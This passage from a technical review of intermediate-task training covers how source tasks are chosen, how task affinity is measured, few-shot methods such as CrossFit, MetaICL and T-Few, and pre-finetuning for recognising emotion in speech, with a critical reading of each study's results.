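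Some of the gains also came from getting the model to learn anything at all from its training examples. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the baseline trained on 1,000 examples scored 62.17%, exactly what a model gets by always answering "yes". Training first on each of 15 of the 42 source tasks left that score unchanged, while other sources raised it to as much as 76.8%.

Poth and colleagues then checked how close each method's top choices came to the best source. Their main measure is

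Regret@k = (best score with any source − best score among the k chosen) / best score with any source.

For RTE, the best source was ANLI, which gave 84.4. If the best of a method's three suggestions is MNLI, at 83.5, its Regret@3 is 0.9/84.4, or about 1%. An average Regret@3 of 1% means that the best of three suggestions scores, on average, 1% below the best available source. Someone who follows the method must still fine-tune three models on the target and hold back enough labelled data to tell which is best.

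A regret of 1% can matter, because regret is measured relative to the whole score rather than the gain from the middle stage. On the similarity task STS, the best source gave a score of 89.9 and skipping the middle stage gave 87.4, so even using no source would have a regret of less than 3%.

The table gives Regret@3 in percent. For the last two columns, the method ranks all candidates with the same kind of output as the target ahead of the rest. Computation is relative to that of text embeddings and assumes that the 42 source models and the sources' embeddings already exist.

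| Method | Computation | BERT | RoBERTa | BERT, same output first | RoBERTa, same output first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Dataset size | 0 | 12.0 | 12.9 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Text embeddings | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Task embeddings | 30 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Short trial runs | 125 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Choosing source datasets by size worked worse than choosing at random. The two largest, Yelp restaurant reviews and SNLI, both harmed performance on most targets. Text embeddings gave the best results without any knowledge of the output type, and they needed a fraction of the computation of the alternatives. The encoder that produced them had been trained on entailment and sentence similarity, which are among the tasks in the experiment, so its advantage on those may be slightly inflated.

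Choosing a source task with the same kind of output as the target cut regret by more than half compared with a random choice. This agrees with the 29-task comparison, and the method needs no computation. Task embeddings, which earlier work had recommended for BERT, did poorly with RoBERTa, so a selection method that works for one model may not work for its successor. The rankings of the 42 sources changed less between the two models, with a correlation of 0.94 when averaged over the targets, though only 0.68 for a single target.

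Poth and colleagues also repeated the ranking with fewer target examples. They scored the whole order of candidates on a scale where 1 is perfect and mistakes near the top count most. Text embeddings from the sentence encoder scored 0.75 with 1,000 target examples and 0.73 with ten. Averages of vectors from an ordinary language model got much worse with so little text, and short trial runs became unreliable below about 25 updates. Of the three methods, the sentence encoder is therefore best suited to ranking sources when data is scarce. Although the ranking used as few as ten examples, Poth and colleagues judged it by transfer to targets with up to 1,000, so the experiment does not show that the same sources would be best for a model fine-tuned on ten.

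### A re-test with smaller gains

In *Exploring the Effectiveness and Consistency of Task Selection in Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested task selection again with 13 source tasks, 10 target tasks and the base T5 model. They froze the model and trained only a soft prompt, a set of 100 vectors placed in front of the input. The prompt trained on a source task then served as the starting point for training on the target task.

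Without a source task, the target tasks averaged 77.2. A randomly chosen source added 0.38 points, and the largest source added 0.52. Choosing the source by text embeddings added 0.72. The best standard method compared the trained prompts, a form of task embedding that takes little compute, and added 0.91. Trying its three top-ranked sources and keeping the best added 1.03. Careful selection therefore added about half a point more than picking at random.

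The best source also changed with the random seed. For COPA, it was a reading comprehension task with one seed, a sentence similarity task with another and the question-matching task QQP with the third. The relative gain from the best source ranged from 7.7% to 26.8%. Much of this variation is probably chance, because COPA's test set is so small, but it still means that such a target hardly has a single best source for a method to predict.

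Lin and colleagues conclude that task type does not reliably predict transfer. This seems to contradict Poth and colleagues, but the two groups define "type" differently. Poth and colleagues sorted tasks by the output layer they need. Lin and colleagues sorted them by content, such as entailment or sentiment, and used T5, which writes every answer as text, so the form of the output was never an obstacle. The smaller gains that Lin and colleagues found may also reflect the larger training sets of some of their target tasks, which had up to 9,000 examples, while Poth and colleagues allowed no more than 1,000.

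### Measuring how tasks affect each other

Similarity is at best an indirect sign that one task will help another. Researchers can measure the effect more directly, and they call it task affinity. Li, Sharma and Zhang (2024), in *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity*, define the pairwise affinity of task i with task j as the score on i of a model trained on both. Measuring this for every pair among 100 tasks takes nearly 5,000 training runs. A second version captures how tasks behave in larger groups. It uses models trained on random subsets of the tasks and averages the scores on i over all subsets that contain both i and j.

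Their method avoids most of this training. They train one model on all tasks, which gives weights θ*, and then treat any model fine-tuned on a few of them as a small step away from it:

f_W(x) ≈ f_θ*(x) + ∇f_θ*(x)·(W − θ*),

where f is the model's output for input x and W the weights after the small step. The only unknown on the right is W, and it enters in the simplest possible way, so finding it becomes an ordinary logistic regression with the gradients as inputs. Li and colleagues compress each gradient to about 200 numbers, which makes the regression fast. On a network of YouTube users with 100 tasks, they estimated the group affinities to within 2.7% at about 3% of the computation. The 2.7% compares squared errors with squared scores. The typical error is therefore about 16% of a typical score, which could blur small differences between tasks.

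Good estimates of affinity do not guarantee better training. In *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves*, Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal (2026) tested an established method, Task Affinity Grouping, on 244 drug-discovery tasks, each predicting whether a compound acts on a particular protein. The method trains one model on all the tasks, records how an update for one task changes the error on each of the others, and groups tasks whose updates reduce each other's error. They found no grouping that reliably beat training on all 244 tasks together. About 90% of the labels in this dataset are missing, so the result may not hold for tasks with complete data.

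Part of the difficulty is that the gains depend so much on the target. *Donors and Recipients* (2025), which examined transfer across tasks and languages, found that some targets improve easily whatever the source. Training on the same task in another language helped more reliably than training on a different task, and the effect of one task on another was hard to predict.

### One bad task in the mixture

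The most detailed recent evidence comes from Siboni and Rostami (2026), *A helps B while B hurts A*, which reports 751 fine-tuning runs on language models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. They used GPT-5-mini to turn 110 neuroscience papers into eight types of exercise, including definitions, multiple choice, critiques of a study's methods, and multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. All the exercises come from the same papers, so differences between them depend less on subject matter than in earlier experiments.

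Every run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among the chosen types. Siboni and Rostami then tested the model on a type outside the mixture, without fine-tuning it on that type. Their results therefore measure the effect of the mixture itself, not how well it prepares a model for later fine-tuning.

They describe the score on a target with a simple sum,

score = μ + Σ βₛzₛ,

where zₛ is 1 if type s is in the mixture and 0 if not, and βₛ is the effect of including it. On the neuroscience papers, this sum explained about three-quarters of the variation in scores on mixtures it had not been fitted to. The number of types in the mixture explained 11% for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, and almost nothing for a second model, Mistral-24B.

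The formula also exposes a general problem with claims about the number of tasks. Suppose that each additional task brings a fixed bonus γ, simply for being one more. With d tasks in the mixture, the bonus is γd. But d is the sum of the zₛ, so

γd + Σ βₛzₛ = Σ (βₛ + γ)zₛ,

and the bonus merges with the effects of the individual tasks. No amount of data can separate them. When scores rise with the number of tasks, all that follows is that the average added task helped. That applies to the rising part of MUPPET's curve as well, and it gives no reason to include a task that does harm.

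One harmful type can cancel most of the benefit of the others. On Qwen3-32B, training on all seven other types raised accuracy on multi-hop questions only from 20% to 22%. Leaving out critiques and two other types, with the same total number of examples, raised it to 34%. The benefit between two types also wasn't always mutual. Adding definitions improved accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points compared with an average type, while adding multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. A similarity score can't represent this difference because it is the same in both directions. When Siboni and Rostami chose types by text similarity, the mixture included the most harmful type in four of eight cases.

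They recorded their predictions for new mixtures before training on them. The average error was 2.3 points, compared with 6.2 for predicting that the mixture makes no difference. A mixture chosen with the 32-billion-weight model also beat the full mixture in 11 of 12 tests on smaller models of the same family, by 4.4 points on average, but accuracy on the other types fell by an average of 2.4 points compared with training on the full mixture.

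An automatic rule scored all these answers by their similarity to answers that GPT-5-mini had written, and no person checked their quality. A mixture with fewer types also contains more examples of each, so some of the gain may come from the extra examples rather than from removing the other types. Siboni and Rostami did not run the experiment that would separate these two effects.

The method needs little computation, since 24 short runs were enough to choose nearly as well as the full set, at about 22 GPU-hours for the largest model. But it needs a lot of labelled data. Although the model trains on no examples of the target, every run must be scored on it, and the neuroscience test set had 14,618 items across the eight types. With a second collection of medical abstracts and only 1,464 test items, Siboni and Rostami could not establish whether choosing the mixture helped.

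## Intermediate training for models that learn from a few examples

Even MUPPET's test of scarce labels used hundreds of examples or more for each target task. From 2021, several groups designed intermediate training stages for users who have only a few dozen examples. These users can either fine-tune a model on their examples or put them in its prompt. A stage that prepares a model for one use does not necessarily prepare it for the other.

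### Fine-tuning on a few examples: CrossFit

In *CrossFit*, Ye, Lin and Ren (2021) tested whether training on many tasks helps a model learn a new one from very little data. They converted 160 English datasets to a single text-to-text format, so no task needs its own head. Each classification task has 16 training examples per class, and every other task has 32. The development set is no larger than the training set, which is more realistic than the hundreds of extra labeled examples in most earlier experiments.

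Ye and colleagues first trained the base BART on one group of tasks, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each task in another group. The baseline skipped the first step. Because the tasks use different scoring scales, they reported the average relative gain, which is the mean over all targets of

(score with the stage − score without it) / score without it.

In their example, one task rises from 50 to 70 (+40%) and another falls from 40 to 30 (−25%), for an average relative gain of 7.5%. This measure can overstate the benefit of intermediate training. A target that rises from 10 to 20 gains 100%, which adds as much to the average as ten targets that each rise from 50 to 55. And if one target rises from 40 to 50 while another falls from 50 to 40, the average relative gain is 2.5%, although the average score has not changed.

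The table shows the gains from ordinary multi-task training.

| Middle-stage tasks | Target tasks | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| 120 of all kinds | 20 of all kinds | 35.1% |
| 42 question answering, no reading comprehension | 9 reading comprehension | 32.8% |
| 61 classification, no paraphrase | 4 paraphrase | 18.2% |
| 57 classification, no entailment | 8 entailment | 16.9% |
| 29 question answering, no multiple choice | 22 multiple choice | 12.2% |
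| 45 classification | 10 classification | 11.7% |
| 23 classification, 22 other | The same 10 | 11.8% |
| 45 other, no classification | The same 10 | 11.9% |

Across all these splits and four training methods, 51% of the target tasks improved by more than 5%, 36% stayed within 5% of the baseline, and 13% got worse by more than 5%. CoLA was again among the tasks that got worse. Ye and colleagues suspect that BART forgot some of what it learned in pre-training, because CoLA and another task that got worse, splitting web domain names into words, resemble its pre-training task of repairing damaged text.

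The last three rows conflict with the 29-task comparison, in which training on the wrong group of tasks did serious damage. In CrossFit, the kind of task made no difference to the average. This may be because the middle-stage datasets were as small as the target datasets, so no task could change the weights much. The shared text format may also have helped by removing the mismatch between heads. Neither experiment distinguishes between these explanations. Using eight times as much data for each middle-stage task also made little difference, improving the average relative gain by only 4%.

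Ye and colleagues also tried MAML, a meta-learning method that seems well suited to this problem. Multi-task training reduces the model's error on the training tasks as it stands, while MAML reduces the error that remains after a step of fine-tuning. For each task, it draws two small batches, A and B, and computes

θ′ = θ − α∇L_A(θ), then θ_new = θ − β∇L_B(θ′),

where L is the error on a batch, α and β are step sizes, and the second gradient is taken with respect to the original θ. On the split with 120 tasks, MAML gained 28.5%, compared with 35.1% for multi-task training. Multi-task training also beat MAML and two cheaper variants of it on half of the eight splits. Limited memory allowed only one step on batch A, whereas real fine-tuning takes many, so this was not MAML at its best. *MeTA-LoRA* (2025) uses a related two-level method on LLaMA2, a Meta model from 2023, with 50 or 100 examples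 per task. Its task-specific step improved results, most clearly for the smaller model and with 50 examples.

### Instruction tuning makes the multi-task stage standard

Later in 2021, two teams trained much larger models on dozens of labelled tasks so that they could handle new tasks without labelled examples. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, started from a Google language model with 137 billion weights. For each of 62 datasets, they wrote ten templates that phrased the task as an instruction, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. They trained the model to follow these instructions and named the result FLAN. This training took less than 2% as many steps as pre-training.

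FLAN was tested on each type of task using a version trained without any dataset of that type, so the version tested on RTE had trained on no entailment data. This is a much stricter test than MUPPET's, because most of MUPPET's target tasks were in its training mix. Without examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on 20 of 25 datasets.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, did something similar with an 11-billion-weight T5. Thirty-six volunteers helped write the prompts, and the team left four types of task out of training, including entailment and sentence completion. The resulting model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of 11 held-out datasets, although it was about 16 times smaller.

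Like MUPPET, FLAN and T0 had a multi-task stage after pre-training, but they used written instructions instead of task-specific heads, so a user can try the model on a new task straight away. When Wei and colleagues trained on the same tasks without instructions, scores on unseen tasks were substantially lower.

FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun tasks, most of which were phrased as sentences to complete. Wei and colleagues point out that instructions are redundant for sentence completion because the model already learned it in pre-training. In models with eight billion weights or fewer, instruction tuning lowered scores on unseen tasks, perhaps because learning roughly 40 tasks used up a small model's capacity.

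"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" describes an experiment that froze the model and trained only a soft prompt of ten vectors on 32 examples of a target task. Starting from FLAN instead of the original pre-trained model often improved the result by more than 10%, even though FLAN had not been trained on any task of the same type.

Instruction tuning has since become routine. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) examines versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 that went through supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning. Some developers also put FLAN's data into midtraining. An instruction-tuned model has therefore already had an intermediate stage before someone fine-tunes it on a few examples, and the practical question is what another one would add.

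### T-Few: a second pass over the same tasks

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, provide one measurement. Their method, T-Few, has three steps:

1. Start from T0, freeze its weights and add a small set of new ones, called (IA)³.
2. Train the new weights on T0's own task mixture, for 100,000 updates with 16 examples each.
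3. Fine-tune the new weights on 20 to 70 examples of the target, for 1,000 updates with eight examples each.

The new weights are scaling factors. In each layer, (IA)³ multiplies some of the activation vectors element by element by a learned vector l, replacing x with l ⊙ x. It rescales the keys and values in attention, which passes information between words, and the activations in the middle of the feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. All factors start at 1, so they change nothing at first. They add 540,000 weights to the three-billion-weight version of T0, or about 0.02%.

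With that version, the second step raised average accuracy on 11 held-out datasets from 64.6 to 65.8. The gain is small because both models had already been through T0's multi-task training. Repeating the mixture could improve only the starting values of the scaling factors, since the other three billion weights were identical in both models. The 1.2 points therefore measure only the benefit of a second multi-task stage.

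Even this gain may depend on T-Few's two extra loss terms, one that lowers the probability of wrong answers and one that corrects for answer length. On the 11-billion-weight T0, removing the second pass over the mixture lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, removing the extra losses lowered it by 4.1, and removing both lowered it by only 2.5. Taken at face value, these figures mean that without the extra losses, the second pass reduced accuracy by 1.6 points.

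The full T-Few recipe scored 72.4 on the 11 datasets. T0 had scored 66.9 with no target examples, so the full recipe, including fine-tuning on a few dozen examples, added 5.5 points. GPT-3 scored 66.6 with the examples in its prompt. Because GPT-3 has to process those examples again for every question, it needed over 1,000 times as much computation per answer as T-Few. Training T-Few took about as much computation as 20 GPT-3 answers.

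This does not prove that fine-tuning beats prompting, since T0 had trained on many labelled tasks and GPT-3 had not. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) calls such direct comparisons unfair for the same reason. But T-Few did work on tasks unlike the usual benchmarks. On RAFT, a set of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each and hidden test answers, it scored 75.8%, compared with 73.5% for people. Liu and colleagues used the same settings for every task, so they needed no extra labels for tuning.

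Liu and colleagues couldn't compare fine-tuning and prompting on T0 itself, because T0 got worse as they put more examples in its prompt. They think this is probably because T0's training prompts contained instructions but no solved examples.

### Training a model to use examples in its prompt

In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) made intermediate training resemble the way the model would later be used. For each update, they picked a task, drew 17 of its labelled examples, and gave the model the first 16 with their answers and the last without. The loss depended only on the last answer. Since the task changed from one update to the next, the model had to work out from the examples what to do.

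They used GPT-2 Large, which has 770 million weights, and 142 datasets, with no overlap between middle-stage tasks and targets. Their best version, Channel MetaICL, turns the problem round. Instead of predicting the label from the input, the model predicts the input from each possible label, and the chosen label is the one that makes the input most probable. By Bayes' rule,

P(y|x) ∝ P(x|y) P(y),

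so if all labels are equally likely beforehand, ranking them by P(x|y) is the same as ranking them by P(y|x).

Min and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the same 16 target examples, with and without a middle stage, so their experiment tests both prompting and fine-tuning on one model. The prompt columns give results for the channel method.

| Middle stage → targets | Prompt, no stage | Prompt, with stage | Fine-tuned, no stage | Fine-tuned, with stage |
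|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large datasets → small datasets | 43.1 | 49.1 | 46.4 | 52.0 |
| Classification → classification | 46.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 53.5 |
| Other tasks → classification | 46.3 | 50.6 | 50.7 | 51.2 |
| Question answering → question answering | 40.8 | 44.9 | 41.8 | 46.7 |
| Other tasks → question answering | 40.8 | 41.9 | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| Other tasks → entailment | 39.9 | 54.6 | 44.3 | 57.0 |
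| Other tasks → paraphrase | 45.4 | 52.2 | 54.7 | 53.7 |

Intermediate training improved prompting in all seven settings and fine-tuning in five. The gain was larger for prompting in six of the seven, which makes sense because the model had been trained for that use. Fine-tuning after intermediate training still had a higher average than prompting in six settings, but its results depended more on which 16 examples were used. On entailment, its average of 57.0 fell to 44.6 with the worst of five sets of examples, while Channel MetaICL fell only from 54.6 to 51.9.

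The variety of tasks mattered as well as their number. Min and colleagues compared 13 varied tasks with 13 that all concerned sentiment, topic or hate speech. In the ordinary version of MetaICL, which predicts the label from the input, the varied set gave a score of 45.6. The narrow set gave 38.8, hardly better than the untrained model's 38.2. The 13 varied tasks also beat the full set of 61, which gave 43.3. In the channel version, the varied and narrow sets differed by only 1.9 points, and the full set did best. Average scores rose as the number of tasks grew from seven to 61, but results varied considerably with the choice of tasks. This test of task number is more convincing than the one behind MUPPET's critical point, because Min and colleagues drew ten different random selections at each size below the full set.

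MetaICL worked on a model far below the size at which FLAN's instruction tuning started to help. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the benefit in a model this small came mainly from learning to use examples. When Min and colleagues trained the same model on the same tasks but gave it no examples at test time, it failed to beat the best plain baseline in most settings.

### Practice tasks made from plain text

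MetaICL needs dozens of labelled datasets. Chen, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Improving In-Context Few-Shot Learning via Self-Supervised Training*, replaced them with four exercises that a program can make from ordinary text:

- **Next sentence:** write the sentence that follows a passage.
- **Missing words:** restore between one and 20 words removed from a passage.
- **Last phrase:** supply the final phrase of a sentence, or judge whether a proposed phrase is the right one.
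- **Classification:** distinguish an original passage from one with shuffled sentences or with text from another document.

To build a training instance, the program turns at least three consecutive sentences into an input and an output for one exercise. It adds examples of the same exercise until the sequence reaches 2,048 word pieces, usually after three to seven examples. The loss covers only the outputs. Earlier examples serve as demonstrations for later ones, so a single instance trains the model with zero, one, two or more demonstrations. In the classification exercise, the program assigns the labels at random in each instance. "True" may mean an original passage in one instance and a shuffled one in the next, and the model can infer which only from the examples.

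Chen and colleagues made about a million instances and trained language models with 125 million and 1.3 billion weights. They tested the models on five SuperGLUE tasks, in which the model ranks possible answers, and on eight Natural-Instructions tasks, in which it writes the answer. A dash in the table means there is no comparable average.

| Middle stage | SuperGLUE, 125M | SuperGLUE, 1.3B | Natural-Instructions, 125M | Natural-Instructions, 1.3B |
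|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 51.8 | 28.6 | 43.8 |
| More pre-training on the same text | 48.3 | 51.7 | 28.9 | 43.7 |
| Four plain-text exercises | 51.0 | 55.6 | 30.0 | 45.5 |
| Human-labelled tasks | – | – | 32.9 | 42.9 |
| Exercises and labelled tasks | – | – | 34.4 | 46.9 |

The second row rules out extra training on the text as the cause. Adding labelled tasks to the exercises also helped. For the larger model, it raised the average by 1.4 points, although labelled tasks alone lowered it. The Natural-Instructions figures come from only 100 test examples per task, so differences of this size are uncertain.

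The SuperGLUE gain is less impressive when broken down by task. About two-thirds of the larger model's gain comes from BoolQ, where its accuracy rose from 48.6% to 61.7%. The model could get about that score, and about its 53.1% on RTE, by always choosing the more common answer, so neither score is evidence that it learned anything from the examples in its prompt.

The gain also depended on how the prompts were worded. Chen and colleagues had rewritten the SuperGLUE prompts to resemble their exercises. With GPT-3's original prompts, the larger model scored 51.1 after the middle stage and 51.8 without it. They argue that the model learned more than a format, because training on exercises with random answers reduced its score to 42.5. But random answers teach a model to ignore the input, which could lower the score even if the correct exercises taught only a format. Results with different numbers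 of examples in the prompt support their claim better. The middle stage raised the larger model's average by 0.4 points with no examples, 4.3 with one and 4.9 with several.

Intermediate training lowered performance when it used only 1% of the training data, and the gains levelled off beyond the full amount. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learns the exercises quickly because it already knows the text from pre-training. The variety of exercises mattered more than the amount of data. On SuperGLUE, the smaller model scored 46.2 without intermediate training, 47.9 with the best single exercise and 51.0 with all four, using the same prompts. Training on classification alone cut the Natural-Instructions average from 28.6 to 3.1, presumably because the model had practised only short labels and these tasks require written answers. Adding two exercises similar to the existing ones left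 the SuperGLUE averages almost unchanged.

### Starting from an instruction-tuned model

T-Few's small gain suggests that a second general multi-task stage helps a model little. An extra stage should be more useful when it teaches something the earlier stages left out. Recent work on ARC puzzles fits this expectation but does not test it cleanly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

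Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, trained instruction-tuned Llama 3 models on synthetic puzzles. For each test puzzle, they then fine-tuned a small set of added weights on the puzzle's two to seven solved pairs. They made up to 250 training examples from these pairs by treating one pair as the question and the others as examples in the prompt, and by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids. The method therefore uses the solved pairs both for training and in the prompt. The model solved about six times as many puzzles with the final fine-tuning as without it. Both models in that comparison had trained on the synthetic puzzles, so the increase measures the effect of the final fine-tuning, not of the synthetic training.

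Two of the paper's other results suggest that performance does not depend only on the model's starting point. After training on the synthetic puzzles, the three-billion-weight model did better than the one-billion-weight model, but fine-tuning on each puzzle's own pairs brought them to the same score, at least on a sample of 80 puzzles. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult and mostly language-based tasks, fine-tuning on ten examples without any synthetic stage raised accuracy to 57.8%, from 50.5% when the ten examples were only included in the prompt.

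Other ARC teams kept an extra training stage. In *Product of Experts with LLMs*, Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025) trained a model first on new examples of 400 public puzzles and then on each test puzzle. It solved 71.6% of the public evaluation set. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes a competition entry that trained a small instruction-tuned Qwen model on several kinds of rule-finding task before fine-tuning it on the test puzzles. These choices show that experienced competitors thought the extra stage worthwhile, but their final scores also depend on several other techniques.

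Instruction tuning does not always help a model use examples on unfamiliar material. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), all but one of the base models beat their instruction-tuned versions on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, when the prompt included one worked example. The experiment did not update the models' weights, so it provides little evidence about fine-tuning, but it suggests that general instruction data can leave gaps that a more specialised training stage might fill.

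The logic-puzzle experiment of Shrestha and colleagues comes closer to a direct test because it compares adding the puzzle stage with training on the target alone. Adding the stage gave better results in mathematics, programming and physics, but not in history. However, they started from Qwen2.5-3B rather than its instruction-tuned version, and a model already trained on long worked solutions would probably gain less from the puzzles.

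## Recognising emotion in speech from 2 to 64 examples

Models that recognise emotion in speech often do much worse on speakers they were not trained on, because people express anger or joy in different ways and a model can overfit to its training speakers. New people often start using a voice assistant, and few labelled recordings of each are available. *Pre-Finetuning for Few-Shot Emotional Speech Recognition* (Chen and Yu, 2023) treated each new speaker as a separate few-shot task and tested whether pre-finetuning on other people's emotional speech would help.

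They describe their study as the first to try pre-finetuning on speech, though the field had already used a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. Chen and Rudnicky (2021), in *Exploring Wav2Vec 2.0 Fine Tuning for Improved Speech Emotion Recognition*, improved results by continuing the pre-training task before fine-tuning on emotion.

### Sixteen starting models and 33,600 trials

Chen and Yu used the base version of Wav2Vec2.0, a speech model with 94.4 million weights. In pre-training, it learns from unlabelled recordings by predicting what belongs in hidden stretches of sound. For pre-finetuning, they chose four collections of emotional speech.

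| Corpus | Utterances | Emotion labels | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-PODCAST | 62,140 | 9 | English podcasts |
| Mandarin Affective Speech | 25,636 | 5 | Mandarin, 68 speakers |
| IEMOCAP | 10,039 | 9 | English, ten speakers |
| MSP-IMPROV | 8,438 | 4 | English, improvised |

Chen and Yu pre-finetuned one model on each possible combination of the four corpora: four single corpora, six pairs, four sets of three, and all four together. With the original Wav2Vec2.0 as the baseline, this gave 16 starting models. Each corpus had its own head, and they divided each loss by ln n, as in MUPPET.

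The target speakers came from another collection, the Emotional Speech Dataset, in which ten English and ten Mandarin speakers say the same sentences in five emotions. The words therefore give no clue to the emotion. For each speaker and emotion, the model learned to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a recording is happy. It trained on 2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 32 or 64 recordings of that speaker, half of them positive, and Chen and Yu ran each condition three times. The number of fine-tuning trials is

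16 models × 20 speakers × 5 emotions × 7 data sizes × 3 repeats = 33,600.

Averaging over so many trials removes much of the variation due to which target examples the model gets, but not the variation from pre-finetuning, because each combination of corpora has only one pre-finetuned model. Small differences between two of these 16 models may come from the seed alone, as with the 20 MNLI models of Choshen and colleagues.

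Fine-tuning stopped after 30 consecutive passes through the data without improvement. This stopping rule normally requires held-out labelled recordings, but the paper does not report how many there were.

### Scores with two, four and eight examples

With two training examples, one positive and one negative, the baseline performed close to chance. Pre-finetuning raised macro F1 to more than 0.60. The gains were largest with two examples and mostly tapered off after 24.

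To measure the value of each corpus, Chen and Yu compared a model pre-finetuned on that corpus alone with one pre-finetuned on the other three. The table gives macro F1, averaged over speakers and emotions.

| Corpus | 2 examples: alone / other three | 4 examples: alone / other three | 8 examples: alone / other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 0.505 / 0.623 | 0.545 / 0.705 | 0.582 / 0.775 |
| MSP-IMPROV | 0.523 / 0.630 | 0.562 / 0.703 | 0.602 / 0.778 |
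| Mandarin Affective Speech | 0.581 / 0.645 | 0.650 / 0.716 | 0.704 / 0.786 |
| MSP-PODCAST | 0.615 / 0.627 | 0.701 / 0.699 | 0.764 / 0.755 |

MSP-PODCAST alone did about as well as the other three together. With 64 examples, the two models scored almost the same, at 0.913 and 0.911.

Pre-finetuning helped with four of the five emotions at every data size, for both English and Mandarin speakers. The exception was surprise, which Chen and Yu point out is labelled in only two of the four corpora, MSP-PODCAST and IEMOCAP. If pre-finetuning had only made Wav2Vec2.0 easier to fine-tune, recognition of surprise should have improved as much as recognition of anger. The result for surprise is therefore some evidence that the model learned about particular emotions, but it is limited because it rests on one emotion.

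All four corpora concern the same task as the target and share the labels anger, sadness and neutral with it. The experiment therefore tests transfer between closely related datasets, like training on MNLI before RTE. Chen and Yu chose this deliberately, citing Padmakumar and colleagues' finding that related tasks can be enough. The experiment can't show whether a middle stage on some other speech task would help a new speaker.

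The target speakers also came from a different collection, with its own recording conditions and acting style, so some of the gain may come from adapting to the new conditions and style rather than to new speakers.

### More corpora or the right corpus

Chen and Yu also averaged the scores by the number of pre-finetuning corpora. With two target examples, a single corpus beat the baseline on average, but at the other six data sizes it could leave the model worse off. The average rose with each corpus added after the first, and the second usually brought the largest gain. They take this as evidence of a critical point like the one in MUPPET, and suggest that training on too few corpora makes Wav2Vec2.0 lose some of its generality.

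The averages can't support a conclusion about the number of corpora, because the mix of models changes at each step. MSP-PODCAST is in one of the four single-corpus models, three of the six pairs, three of the four sets of three, and the full set. Its share rises from 1/4 to 1/2 to 3/4 to 1. The average amount of training data rises in the same proportion, from about 26,600 utterances to 53,100, 79,700 and 106,300. Suppose that MSP-PODCAST were the only corpus with any effect, raising the score from a to b. The average over models with n corpora would then be

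a + (n/4)(b − a),

which rises steadily with n although three of the four corpora contribute nothing.

As a partial check, the table below averages the published scores, first over all the models and then only over those with MSP-PODCAST.

| Models | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corpus, average of all four | 0.556 | 0.614 | 0.663 |
| Three corpora, average of all four | 0.631 | 0.706 | 0.774 |
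| MSP-PODCAST alone | 0.615 | 0.701 | 0.764 |
| MSP-PODCAST and two others, average of three | 0.633 | 0.708 | 0.780 |

Going from one corpus to three appears to add 0.075 to 0.111, but adding two corpora to MSP-PODCAST adds only 0.007 to 0.018. Most of the apparent benefit of more corpora therefore comes from a higher chance of including MSP-PODCAST, the best one.

Combining corpora did help when MSP-PODCAST was absent. The other three together beat the best single one, Mandarin Affective Speech, by about 0.05 at all three data sizes. But together they have 44,113 utterances and Mandarin Affective Speech has 25,636, so the gain could come from the amount of data, its variety or both. Size alone does not explain all the results, because the best set of three corpora left out Mandarin Affective Speech, although the sets without IEMOCAP or MSP-IMPROV were larger.

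An experiment that fixed the total number of utterances would separate these causes, for example by comparing 8,000 from one corpus with 2,000 from each of four, but Chen and Yu did not run one. Their single-corpus results show that a middle stage can do harm, since IEMOCAP lowered scores with 32 and 64 target examples even on average across all the combinations that included it. But the results don't establish that one corpus is too few. With eight examples, the single-corpus scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.76, and an average over such different models is weak evidence of what one well-chosen corpus can do.

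### Learning to transcribe first

*Two-stage Finetuning of Wav2vec 2.0 for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Gao, Chu and Kawahara, 2023), from the same conference, tested a middle stage less closely related to the target task. The same base model was trained first to transcribe speech and then to recognise emotion, using a subset of IEMOCAP with 5,531 utterances and four emotions. The experiment tests whether a different speech task can prepare a model for emotion recognition, though it is not few-shot, since the model trained on thousands of utterances.

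Gao and colleagues trained the two tasks in separate stages because the tasks can pull the weights in opposite directions. If the gradients of the two losses have a negative cosine similarity, a small gradient step that lowers one loss raises the other. Transcription is also the harder task and can dominate joint training. They first trained all 12 upper layers on transcription, then froze the lowest four of these and trained the other eight on emotion recognition. The scores are unweighted accuracy, which is the share of each emotion's utterances that the model labels correctly, averaged over the four emotions.

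| Training | Unweighted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Emotion only | 72.1 |
| Emotion and transcription together | 73.2 |
| Transcription, then emotion | 74.3 |
| Emotion and gender together | 72.9 |
| Gender, then emotion | 64.3 |
| Transcription and gender, then emotion | 74.5 |
| The same, with a direct link from a lower layer to the gender head | 76.1 |

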